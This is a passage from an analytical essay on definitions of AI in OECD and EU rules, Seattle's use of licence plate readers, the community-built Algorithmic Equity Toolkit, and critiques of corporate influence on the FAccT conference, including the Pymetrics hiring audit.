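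This weakens the paper's argument against human-type definitions, because such definitions now describe many products regulators must deal with. It also means that people concerned about highly capable AI can be concerned about present systems. The case for discussing plate readers and face-matching software is as strong as it was in 2020, because it does not depend on more capable systems being far away.

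### The OECD definition and the EU AI Act

Krafft and colleagues wanted a definition that covered both current and future AI, that non-experts could understand, and that officials could use for reporting and oversight. They recommended one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The definition's 2019 text described an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives".

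A plate reader meets this definition because its output influences what police do. The authors also liked its reference to human objectives, which made clear that the goals come from people, not the machine. This helps critics ask who chose the goals.

OECD countries changed the definition in November 2023 (OECD, 2024). The OECD now defines an AI system as one that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs. The countries also added "content" to the list of outputs, to cover systems that produce text and images, and recognised that some systems continue to adapt after people start using them.

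It also drops "human-defined". The OECD explains that developers do not directly program all of a system's objectives. A large language model such as ChatGPT acquires some by imitating human text and some through training on people's feedback. The new wording describes such systems more accurately, but it removes the feature that Krafft and colleagues had specifically praised.

The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same definition as the revised OECD text. Neither compares machines with people, so both are close to the ideal-type definitions that most researchers preferred in 2019. This similarity does not show that the paper influenced them, because the OECD had adopted its original definition before the paper came out and says it revised the text partly to keep up with generative AI and to align with rules in the EU and Japan.

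The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply the Act's definition. The main test is whether a system can infer how to produce its outputs, for example by learning from data or reasoning from encoded knowledge. The guidelines exclude software that only follows fixed rules written by people, such as ordinary spreadsheets, database searches and a chess program that evaluates positions by preset rules.

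On this reading, a plate reader that learned to recognise characters from labelled images would count as AI. A program that only checked those characters against a list of wanted cars would not, even though a mistake in the list could lead police to stop the wrong driver. Katell and colleagues took a broader view, arguing that even Microsoft Excel should come under review when officials use it in automated decisions. A decision may harm people just as much whether or not the software behind it meets a definition of AI.

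The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems that meet the definition will face no requirements under the Act, whose strictest rules cover prohibited and high-risk uses. The European Parliament adopted an amendment at first reading that postpones the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.

### Surveillance as an uneven risk

While at Oxford, Krafft set out their own priorities in *AI, Society, and Social Justice*, a short introduction to a discussion session. It emphasised the use of AI in mass digital surveillance and its "disparate risks to historically surveilled and historically marginalized communities", such as communities of colour in the United States. Krafft said these concerns had motivated them to take part in activism, including the American Civil Liberties Union's campaign for surveillance regulation.

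Recent uses of plate readers support the view that the risk is uneven. Axios' *How Seattle's surveillance could threaten its safe haven promises* (2025) reported that Denver's audit logs contained more than 1,400 immigration-related searches of plate data, although the city had given assurances that nobody would use the data that way. Authorities in Texas reportedly used such data to track women suspected of seeking abortions.

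In these cases, the danger came from what people did with the data, so more accurate software would not have removed it. Seattle's staff therefore had good reason to think about data collection and privacy, even though they overlooked the algorithms. Rules on data also need enforcement. In a 2024 review, Seattle's auditor found that the transportation department only partly complied with the surveillance regulations. Its access logs were incomplete, and it deleted data inconsistently.

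Seattle's mayor, Katie Wilson, halted the use of plate readers in mid-March 2026 during a wider review of surveillance, according to Axios' *Seattle pauses plate reader surveillance* (2026). Residents and more than a dozen community groups asked the city to shut down the readers and its surveillance cameras for good. Wilson had also paused an expansion of police cameras, but PubliCola reported that she later defended the expansion as a way to prevent violence and help grieving families see crimes solved. If cameras do help with such crimes, some of the people who benefit most could live in the communities that Krafft considers most at risk from surveillance.

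## A toolkit made with community groups and a critique of industry funding

Seattle's surveillance ordinance lets residents comment on the technologies their city uses, but advocacy groups often lacked the knowledge to question what officials and vendors told them. Krafft, Young and Katell tried to provide that knowledge with the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit (AEKit). They later examined their own field, including who pays for research on the harms of algorithms.

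### How community groups changed the plan

Katell and colleagues trace the project to conversations in May 2018 with the ACLU of Washington. The organization wanted technical experts to support its work on technology policy, and it wanted help explaining why officials should involve communities. That summer the researchers studied the surveillance technologies Seattle had disclosed. In January 2019 they proposed a tool for policymakers that included a way to identify algorithmic systems and a checklist of warning signs.

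The partners changed most of this plan. In February 2019 they asked to take part throughout, not only in panels near the end. In June, the ACLU's advice led the team to write for community organisers instead of officials. The team also met members of Densho, which preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans, and of the Washington branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations. These meetings narrowed the toolkit's purpose to helping people during public comment periods.

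In July the participants saw early drafts and asked for less technical language. The data scientists advising the team wanted full descriptions of methods such as clustering and classification, but these terms easily overwhelmed the community organisers. The team moved towards questions about how people use a system, such as whether its operators learn how accurate it is.

In August the team held three panels with people from communities that surveillance had harmed. They used Diverse Voices, a method Young had helped develop for improving technology policy documents with comments from under-represented groups. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes one panel of activists for race and social justice, one for immigrants' rights and one for formerly incarcerated people. The team paid the panellists and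 asked them which parts were most and least useful. After hearing their answers, the team shortened the guides for use in the field and put more emphasis on harm.

Community groups therefore changed who the toolkit was for, when people would use it and how it was written. Its demonstration of face recognition, however, began when a data science institute at the University of Washington encouraged the team to add something technical for students to learn from. The institute ran the summer programme where the students worked on the toolkit.

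### Questioning a licence plate reader

A licence plate reader looks like a camera, so people can easily miss the software inside it. The flowchart helps them find it through yes-or-no questions. In the released version these include the following, with the answers for a plate reader:

- Does the technology record or respond to input data? Yes, it photographs passing cars.
- Does it make guesses, predictions or suggestions, or help people make them? Yes, it works out which characters are on the plate.
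- Does it find patterns in data or identify things in it? Yes, it picks out the plate and the characters.
- Does it use other recorded data? Yes, it compares the number with a list of wanted vehicles.

The user concludes that the reader is "probably" an automated decision system, software that helps officials make decisions about people or makes those decisions itself. The other possible results are that a technology probably isn't an automated decision system but may be a surveillance tool, or that it is probably neither. Krafft and colleagues chose this cautious wording to encourage people to look into borderline cases. They also avoided asking whether a machine can "see", because comparing software with people can make simple software seem not to count as AI, or make software seem more intelligent than it is.

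The questionnaire covers two ways a system can do harm. A technical failure happens when the system doesn't work as intended. For example, some license plate readers don't detect which state issued a plate, so police could mistake an Arizona driver for a Pennsylvania driver with a similar plate number. A social failure can happen even when the system works perfectly. If police use a reader to find people with unpaid parking tickets, it may mostly catch people who were too poor to pay, and in the United States poverty is closely tied to race.

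An advocate might ask who besides the manufacturer has tested a plate reader's accuracy, how officers learn to spot errors, and whether the city will use the data for other purposes. The last question is especially important for plate readers because Denver's logs include immigration-related searches.

The partners wanted questions that were hard but wouldn't "stump" officials. The team also dropped a plan for a checklist that would rate a system as low, medium or high risk, and left community groups to reach their own view. It cut back the questions on privacy and data security because Seattle already had policies on both. Advocates in a city without such policies would need to put those questions back.

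For the face recognition demonstration, the team used a program called OpenFace to compare ten photos of celebrities with a database of 60 others. The web page showed the eight closest matches for each. Similarity scores were generally higher for celebrities with darker skin, which the team considered consistent with research showing that the accuracy of face recognition varies with skin tone. With only ten photos, the demonstration can illustrate that research but adds very little evidence to it.

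### Limits and lessons

Katell and colleagues worried that a demonstration of errors would suggest they wanted accurate face recognition. They thought a perfectly accurate system could be more troubling, because it would make watching everyone easier. To reduce this risk, they planned to show case studies and comments from community members beside the demonstration. The released toolkit does not list the demonstration among its parts. According to the questionnaire's page on the ACLU of Washington website, a system may be "too invasive or risky by design", which is reason enough to reject it.

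Katell et al. (2020) raise the same concern in *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*, as one of three lessons from the project. If people describe the problem as bias, better data looks like the solution, and they may never ask whether anyone should use the technology. The other two lessons are that many useful remedies are not technical, and that community organisations benefit most from materials made for their own area. The last lesson implies that the toolkit, which Krafft launched from Oxford and recommended to British readers, may be less useful to them, though its more general questions apply in any city.

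Katell and colleagues also admit that the groups they worked with had conflicting priorities, that experts disagree about what counts as AI, and that it was hard to be both simple and correct. They worry that people could misuse reviews of algorithms, much as wealthy communities in the United States have used environmental reviews to block new housing. One remedy they suggest is an independent review of both risks and benefits. The released questionnaire does not seem to have taken up this idea, since none of the seven questions that Krafft and colleagues quote from it is about a system's possible benefits, such as solving crimes or saving time.

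### The released version and its reception

The ACLU of Washington published the toolkit in May 2020. Besides the flowchart and questionnaire, it contains a worksheet and a map, with definitions, of how the parts of a system fit together. Users write down on the worksheet what the vendor and the government each say a technology is for, then consider how people could misuse it. The team tested the files with screen readers for blind users but could not find money for translations.

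A month later, members of the ACLU's coalition who had never seen the toolkit tried it in a one-hour online meeting. After less than a minute's introduction to each part, they applied it to one of three technologies: software that assesses defendants before trial, Clearview AI's face recognition, and a Covid contact-tracing app. Krafft and colleagues report that people with different technical backgrounds could use it easily. Most found the questionnaire very useful, and two working on state campaigns said the toolkit would inform their work.

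This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the participants belonged to a coalition that had helped make the toolkit, and they gave their opinions to its designers. The meeting also could not show whether advocates later used the questions at public hearings, whether officials answered, or whether any city changed a decision as a result.

Later reviews describe the toolkit as unusual. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies. Most treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and recommended involving other people without explaining how. Wong and colleagues name the AEKit as an exception because it supports non-technical work and campaigns by community groups. They chose toolkits that showed some sign of use, such as a high place in search results, but could not confirm how widely any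 of them were used.

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 people who do such work. About half the tools dealt with standards and principles. Fewer than 50 helped auditors discover harms, and only a few of those, including the AEKit, were for finding and working with the people affected. The interviewees saw a need for more tools of this kind. The OECD also lists the toolkit in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, as *Algorithmic Equity Toolkit (AEKit)*, but the listing is not evidence that anyone uses it.

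Krafft and colleagues believed the AEKit was the first policy toolkit to help communities govern algorithms themselves. That claim depends on a narrow description of the toolkit, because AI Now's *Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit* also helps advocates investigate government algorithms and plan campaigns. The AEKit project's website at the eScience Institute lists AI Now's toolkit among its inspirations. The AEKit is more distinctive for how much its users shaped it.

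### From tobacco to technology

The FAccT conference published the team's papers on the toolkit in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 it published another of the team's papers, in which Young and colleagues argued that the conference itself suffered from corporate capture, in which companies influence the research or regulation meant to examine them.

In 2018, academics withdrew from a privacy conference in Amsterdam because its sponsors included Palantir, whose software American immigration authorities used. Such protests had already inspired Krafft, Young and Katell to organise a panel, "Patron or Poison?", and an accompanying campaign about industry funding at a conference on computer-supported cooperative work.

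The 2022 paper begins with older industries. Tobacco companies spent decades funding research that did not threaten them, such as work on heredity and cancer. Their lawyers then cited the results as independent evidence that the link between smoking and lung disease was uncertain. The companies could influence which questions scientists studied, so they did not need anyone to fake a study.

Research on drugs provides stronger evidence, because reviewers can compare many trials of similar treatments. Reviews covering studies from 1966 to 2002 found that company-funded trials were more likely to favour the sponsor's product. The trials could be rigorous, but the bias came partly from which results sponsors published and how they interpreted them.

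The comparison gives good reason to expect a similar problem in AI, where companies also fund research on their own products, but it does not show how large the problem is at FAccT. Measuring that would require comparing many audits with and without company funding, as the medical reviewers did with trials.

### The Pymetrics audit

Young and colleagues instead examined one paper in detail, an audit of hiring software that Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and colleagues published at FAccT in 2021. Pymetrics sold the software to screen job applicants. Applicants completed tasks similar to those in an IQ test, and a model scored how closely they resembled employees the employer considered successful. Pymetrics funded the audit and set its scope, and four of the eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive.

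The audit found that the software met the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on discrimination in hiring. Under it, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a test passes 50% of men, for example, it should pass at least 40% of women.

Young and colleagues object that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness. Passing the rule does not show that resemblance to current staff is a good reason to hire someone, or that the test is fair to people whose identities and abilities do not fit legal categories. They also object to the company's claim that outsiders had "independently audited" the product. The audit itself cites a definition under which external auditors have no privileged access to a system and no formal association with its maker.

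The auditors had a reasonable defence. They disclosed the funding, the employees' role and the limits on their work. They said they had complete independence and that Pymetrics did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. Working with the company also gave them access to source code that outsiders could not have examined. A narrow check can still be useful, since employers need to know whether software meets the legal guideline.

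Readers knew about the conflict of interest because it was disclosed, but they still had to trust researchers who depended on the company for money and access. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually give access only to people willing to say nice things about their technology. Outside audits avoid that problem but can miss things that are visible only in the source code.

### How strong is the case against FAccT?

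Young and colleagues make their most serious accusation without direct evidence. They thought it unlikely that anyone would have submitted the audit if it had contradicted the company's claims, which is plausible given what happens in drug research. Knowing whether the contract protected the researchers' right to publish a bad result would help, but the critique does not discuss this.

They also argue that Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance at FAccT in its marketing. But the company post they cite for the words "independently audited" is dated 13 May 2020, almost ten months before the conference. The post shows that Pymetrics used the audit to promote itself, but not that FAccT's approval helped.

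Young and colleagues describe companies as the conference's main sponsors, but the lists of sponsors also don't settle this. Six of the 11 sponsors they name for 2021 were companies, including Google DeepMind, Facebook AI and Microsoft. In 2019, five of the 11 were companies, and most of the others were charitable foundations. Companies may have given more money than the foundations, but the lists don't include amounts.

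The critique is stronger on industry's influence over who runs the conference. At least nine members of the steering committee listed technology companies as their affiliation, and nobody on the executive committee came from a civil rights or activist organisation. Wilson was on the executive committee when the conference accepted the audit. Peer review was anonymous, so this does not show favouritism, but conflict-of-interest rules exist to manage this kind of overlap.

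Company ties do not always lead to favourable research. Michael Madaio worked at Microsoft Research when he and his co-authors criticised AI ethics toolkits, including some of Microsoft's. FAccT also published Young and colleagues' attack on its sponsors. Young and colleagues answer that critics who publish at the conference lend it credibility and so strengthen the companies behind it. There is some truth in that, but it makes their theory of capture hard to test, because both criticism and its absence would count as signs of capture.

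The critics disclosed ties of their own. Young reported a recent internship at Microsoft Research, and the team acknowledged a social relationship with the founder of Parity, a competitor of Pymetrics. Krafft reported that a research grant paid one sixth of their salary and the rest came from a university fund into which they had "limited visibility". These ties support the critics' claim that individual researchers often cannot trace the money behind their work, and they do not discredit the wider argument.

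### Three demands

Young and colleagues wanted FAccT to lead the computing profession in managing conflicts of interest. They proposed a shared registry that would track funding over time for laboratories, departments and institutions, so that individuals would not have to investigate their own employers. FAccT had already started to change its rules. In 2021 it did not require full disclosure during review, but for 2022 it introduced more detailed funding disclosures for each paper and an optional form on what part a funder or employer had played at each stage of the research.

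A registry would make it possible to compare research by funding source, which the critique could not do. But it would not stop a company from choosing the research questions. An end to company sponsorship is not among the three demands, although Young and colleagues say FAccT is poorly placed to examine technology companies while those companies fund and lead it.

Second, they wanted many more activists and advocates to take part, possibly as a majority. They asked the organisers to pay activists to join focus groups and say what would make the conference worth their time. One of their models was a 2022 meeting on social media in South Asia and Africa, whose speakers included Gulalai Ismail, a Pashtun human rights activist. She credited an online campaign with securing her release after the Pakistani government detained her. Young later worked on *Blooming in Muddy Waters* (Tafesse, Young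 and colleagues, 2023), a report on inclusion at AI ethics conferences that also covers travel support and conference locations.

Companies can also fund activism. In 2020, Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop in Barcelona for a fair with activist magazines and workshops. Young and colleagues call it FAccT's most successful event for activist views so far, but add that it gave Google a radical image.

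Third, they wanted open disagreement. They drew on agonism, a theory of politics associated with the Belgian philosopher Chantal Mouffe. She holds that some conflict is unavoidable because people have different interests and positions, and that an apparent consensus always leaves someone out. A democracy should therefore make room for conflict instead of hiding it. For FAccT, this would mean formal debates, critical workshops in the main programme, and a town hall meeting on funding.

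Krafft's doctoral thesis described how a group can act as one agent if its members share goals and beliefs. Mouffe writes about groups whose members do not share goals, which better describes companies and the people their products harm. An agonistic conference would still need the companies to attend so that others could argue with them. It might also conflict with Young and colleagues' advice to "follow the lead" of the most marginalised people, who often disagree with one another, for example about police cameras.

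### Other explanations and later research

Industry money may not be the only reason for FAccT's shortcomings. In *CounterFAccTual*, presented at the same 2022 conference, Gansky and Mcdonald argued that FAccT researchers focus too much on how developers design systems and too little on what happens when people use them. Their main example is detailed documentation for datasets and models, which helps an injured person only if a court or regulator is able and willing to act on it. Funding disclosures likewise do little unless reviewers, editors or officials respond to them.

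Later research on corporate capture has examined governments rather than conferences. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 ways companies gain influence over AI regulation, including lobbying, political donations and hiring former officials. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common types involved shaping public debate and evading or disputing the law. One of the most frequent justifications was that regulation stifles innovation.

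Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture there is, and news reports are more likely to cover conflict than ordinary cooperation. The researchers also describe large technology companies as major sponsors of FAccT, but their source appears to be the 2022 critique, so they do not independently confirm its claim. Both papers appeared at FAccT.
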